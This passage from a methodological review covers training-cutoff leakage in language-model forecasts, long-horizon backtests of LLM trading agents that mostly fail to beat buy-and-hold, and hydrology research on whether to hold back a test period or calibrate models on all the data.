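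Comparing a model's scores from before and after its training cutoff doesn't establish whether there was leakage either. Forecasts can get worse further past the cutoff even without leakage, because the model's latest legitimate information comes from just before it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after their cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern analysts usually interpret as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from this effect, however many questions there are.

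Researchers have proposed two kinds of outside evidence for leakage. One is a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since error should rise gradually without leakage. The other is a similar model whose training data cannot include any of the outcomes, which shows how much the error would change without leakage. Both methods detected leaked information that the researchers had deliberately planted in a model. However, the jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, while a test over decades depends on events long before it. A model trained without any of those outcomes would also be too outdated for a fair comparison.

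Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before the forecast date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and used it to choose shares based on news from January 2007 to July 2023. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a larger, ordinary model. They conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability was real. The rest is some mixture of leakage in the ordinary model and lower ability in the date-limited ones, because one of the ordinary models had trained on about 31 times as much text. Qian and colleagues found that small date-limited models scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs, so they may lack knowledge that a forecaster at the time would have had.

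Another option is to reduce the influence of memorised outcomes while the model writes its answer, as in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026). This method cut the average return in tests on past data by 67% for the most affected of five models. Returns in 2025 changed little for the three larger models, which suggests that the method mainly removed recall rather than skill. But the test covered only five very large companies.

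### Language models that trade shares

Early studies of trading with language models covered short periods. FinMem and FinAgent, agents that use a language model to decide when to buy and sell, were each tested on five or six stocks over six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reran both agents. On Tesla shares over about six months, FinMem's published Sharpe ratio was 2.68, but the rerun produced 0.93 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.40 with another.

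They then tested the agents on data from 2004 to 2024. To avoid choosing companies because they were already known to have succeeded, they drew from the members of the S&P 500 at the time, including companies that later left the stock exchange. The table gives average Sharpe ratios for two ways of choosing the shares. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values.

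| Strategy | Randomly chosen shares | Shares that had recently risen |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | **0.32** | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | **0.54** |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

Neither agent had a significant alpha, the return that exposure to the market does not explain. The underlying models' training data probably covered most of these years, but this leakage should have helped the agents, so it cannot explain why they did badly.

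The study also reports that the agents took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. In years when the index rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.28 for buying and holding. But the index fell that much only in 2008, since its fall in 2022 was slightly less than 20%. The finding about falling markets therefore rests on one year, regardless of how many shares the agents traded in it.

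*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the returns of five trading agents, all using GPT-4o, before and after that model's cutoff. The two test periods were half-years in 2021 and 2024 in which the market rose by nearly the same amount. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Leakage is a likely cause, because GPT-4o could answer most questions about past prices. But the comparison has only one period on each side of the cutoff, so the agents' strategies may simply have suited 2021 better.

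Wang added newer models and stricter controls. The test covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the period from January to November 2026. Wang hid company names and dates in some runs, and the agents always saw headlines only after publication. Without this timing control, a simple rule that traded on company news earned 0.32% per trade, because matching headlines to prices by date let it trade at the 4 p.m. price on news from later that evening. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

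In 91 runs with six models, no agent had a significant alpha. That alone is weak evidence, because a year is a short test. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, and recording returns hourly instead of daily doesn't reduce it. One year therefore gives a 95% interval about 4 units wide, and the typical width in Wang's data was 3.9. Chance also affected the agents' decisions, since two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

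Wang's other checks are more informative. The agents' choices did about as well as randomly chosen shares from the same industry on the same day. In tests with two of the models, the agents earned as much without headlines as with them. These results make it unlikely that the agents had a large advantage in choosing shares. The test used small and mid-size models, so the results do not cover the strongest ones available in late 2026.

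Trading costs can also remove much of an apparent advantage. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a one-year reproduction of another agent in which subtracting costs lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

The safest test of a language model uses only events after its training cutoff, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that this leaves a short test period and little statistical power. Developers also replace their models long before several new eras have passed. For now, an analyst must choose between a long test that leakage may have distorted and one without leakage that covers about one era.

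### Hold back a test period, or use all the data?

Analysts with few eras also have to decide whether they can spare one for testing. Hydrologists usually fit a river model to part of the record and check it on the rest. *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration* (Shen, Tolson and Mai, 2022) compared this practice with fitting the model to all the data and skipping the check. According to the Earth science magazine Eos, the study used two models, 463 American catchments and 50 ways of dividing the data. Shen, Mai and Tolson said in a presentation that this came to nearly one million experiments.

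Fitting models to all the data was the most reliable choice. Fitting to older data and checking on newer data gave worse predictions for the final test period in every analysis. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018) had already found that models fitted to the full record were more robust, in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*.

Drift is one explanation, because an analyst who holds back the latest ten years makes the model predict at least ten years ahead. In the earlier example of a steadily drifting mean, forecasting ten periods ahead instead of estimating the present value raised the squared error from 0.15 to 0.56. The held-back period also provides little information about which model is better. If scores vary between eras with a standard deviation of 0.03, a single test era is not enough to tell whether a model is 0.02 better or no better.

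The argument for holding data back is that an untested model may be useless. River models have few parameters and follow known physical processes, so even a poor one usually behaves somewhat like a river. A flexible model or a trading rule can fit the past perfectly and still be useless. Shen and colleagues' own conclusion depends on a test period that was not used to fit the models, and according to Eos, other types of model still need testing. Holding data back is not a complete safeguard, because an analyst who keeps revising a model until it passes has in effect fitted it to the test data. Bailey and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for investment strategies.

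*Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration* (Shen, 2023) recommends testing a model first, then refitting it to all the data before using it. The test shows whether the method of building models works, and the refit includes the most recent data in the final model. This leaves no past data for testing the final model, so the analyst should record its forecasts and compare them with the outcomes as they arrive.
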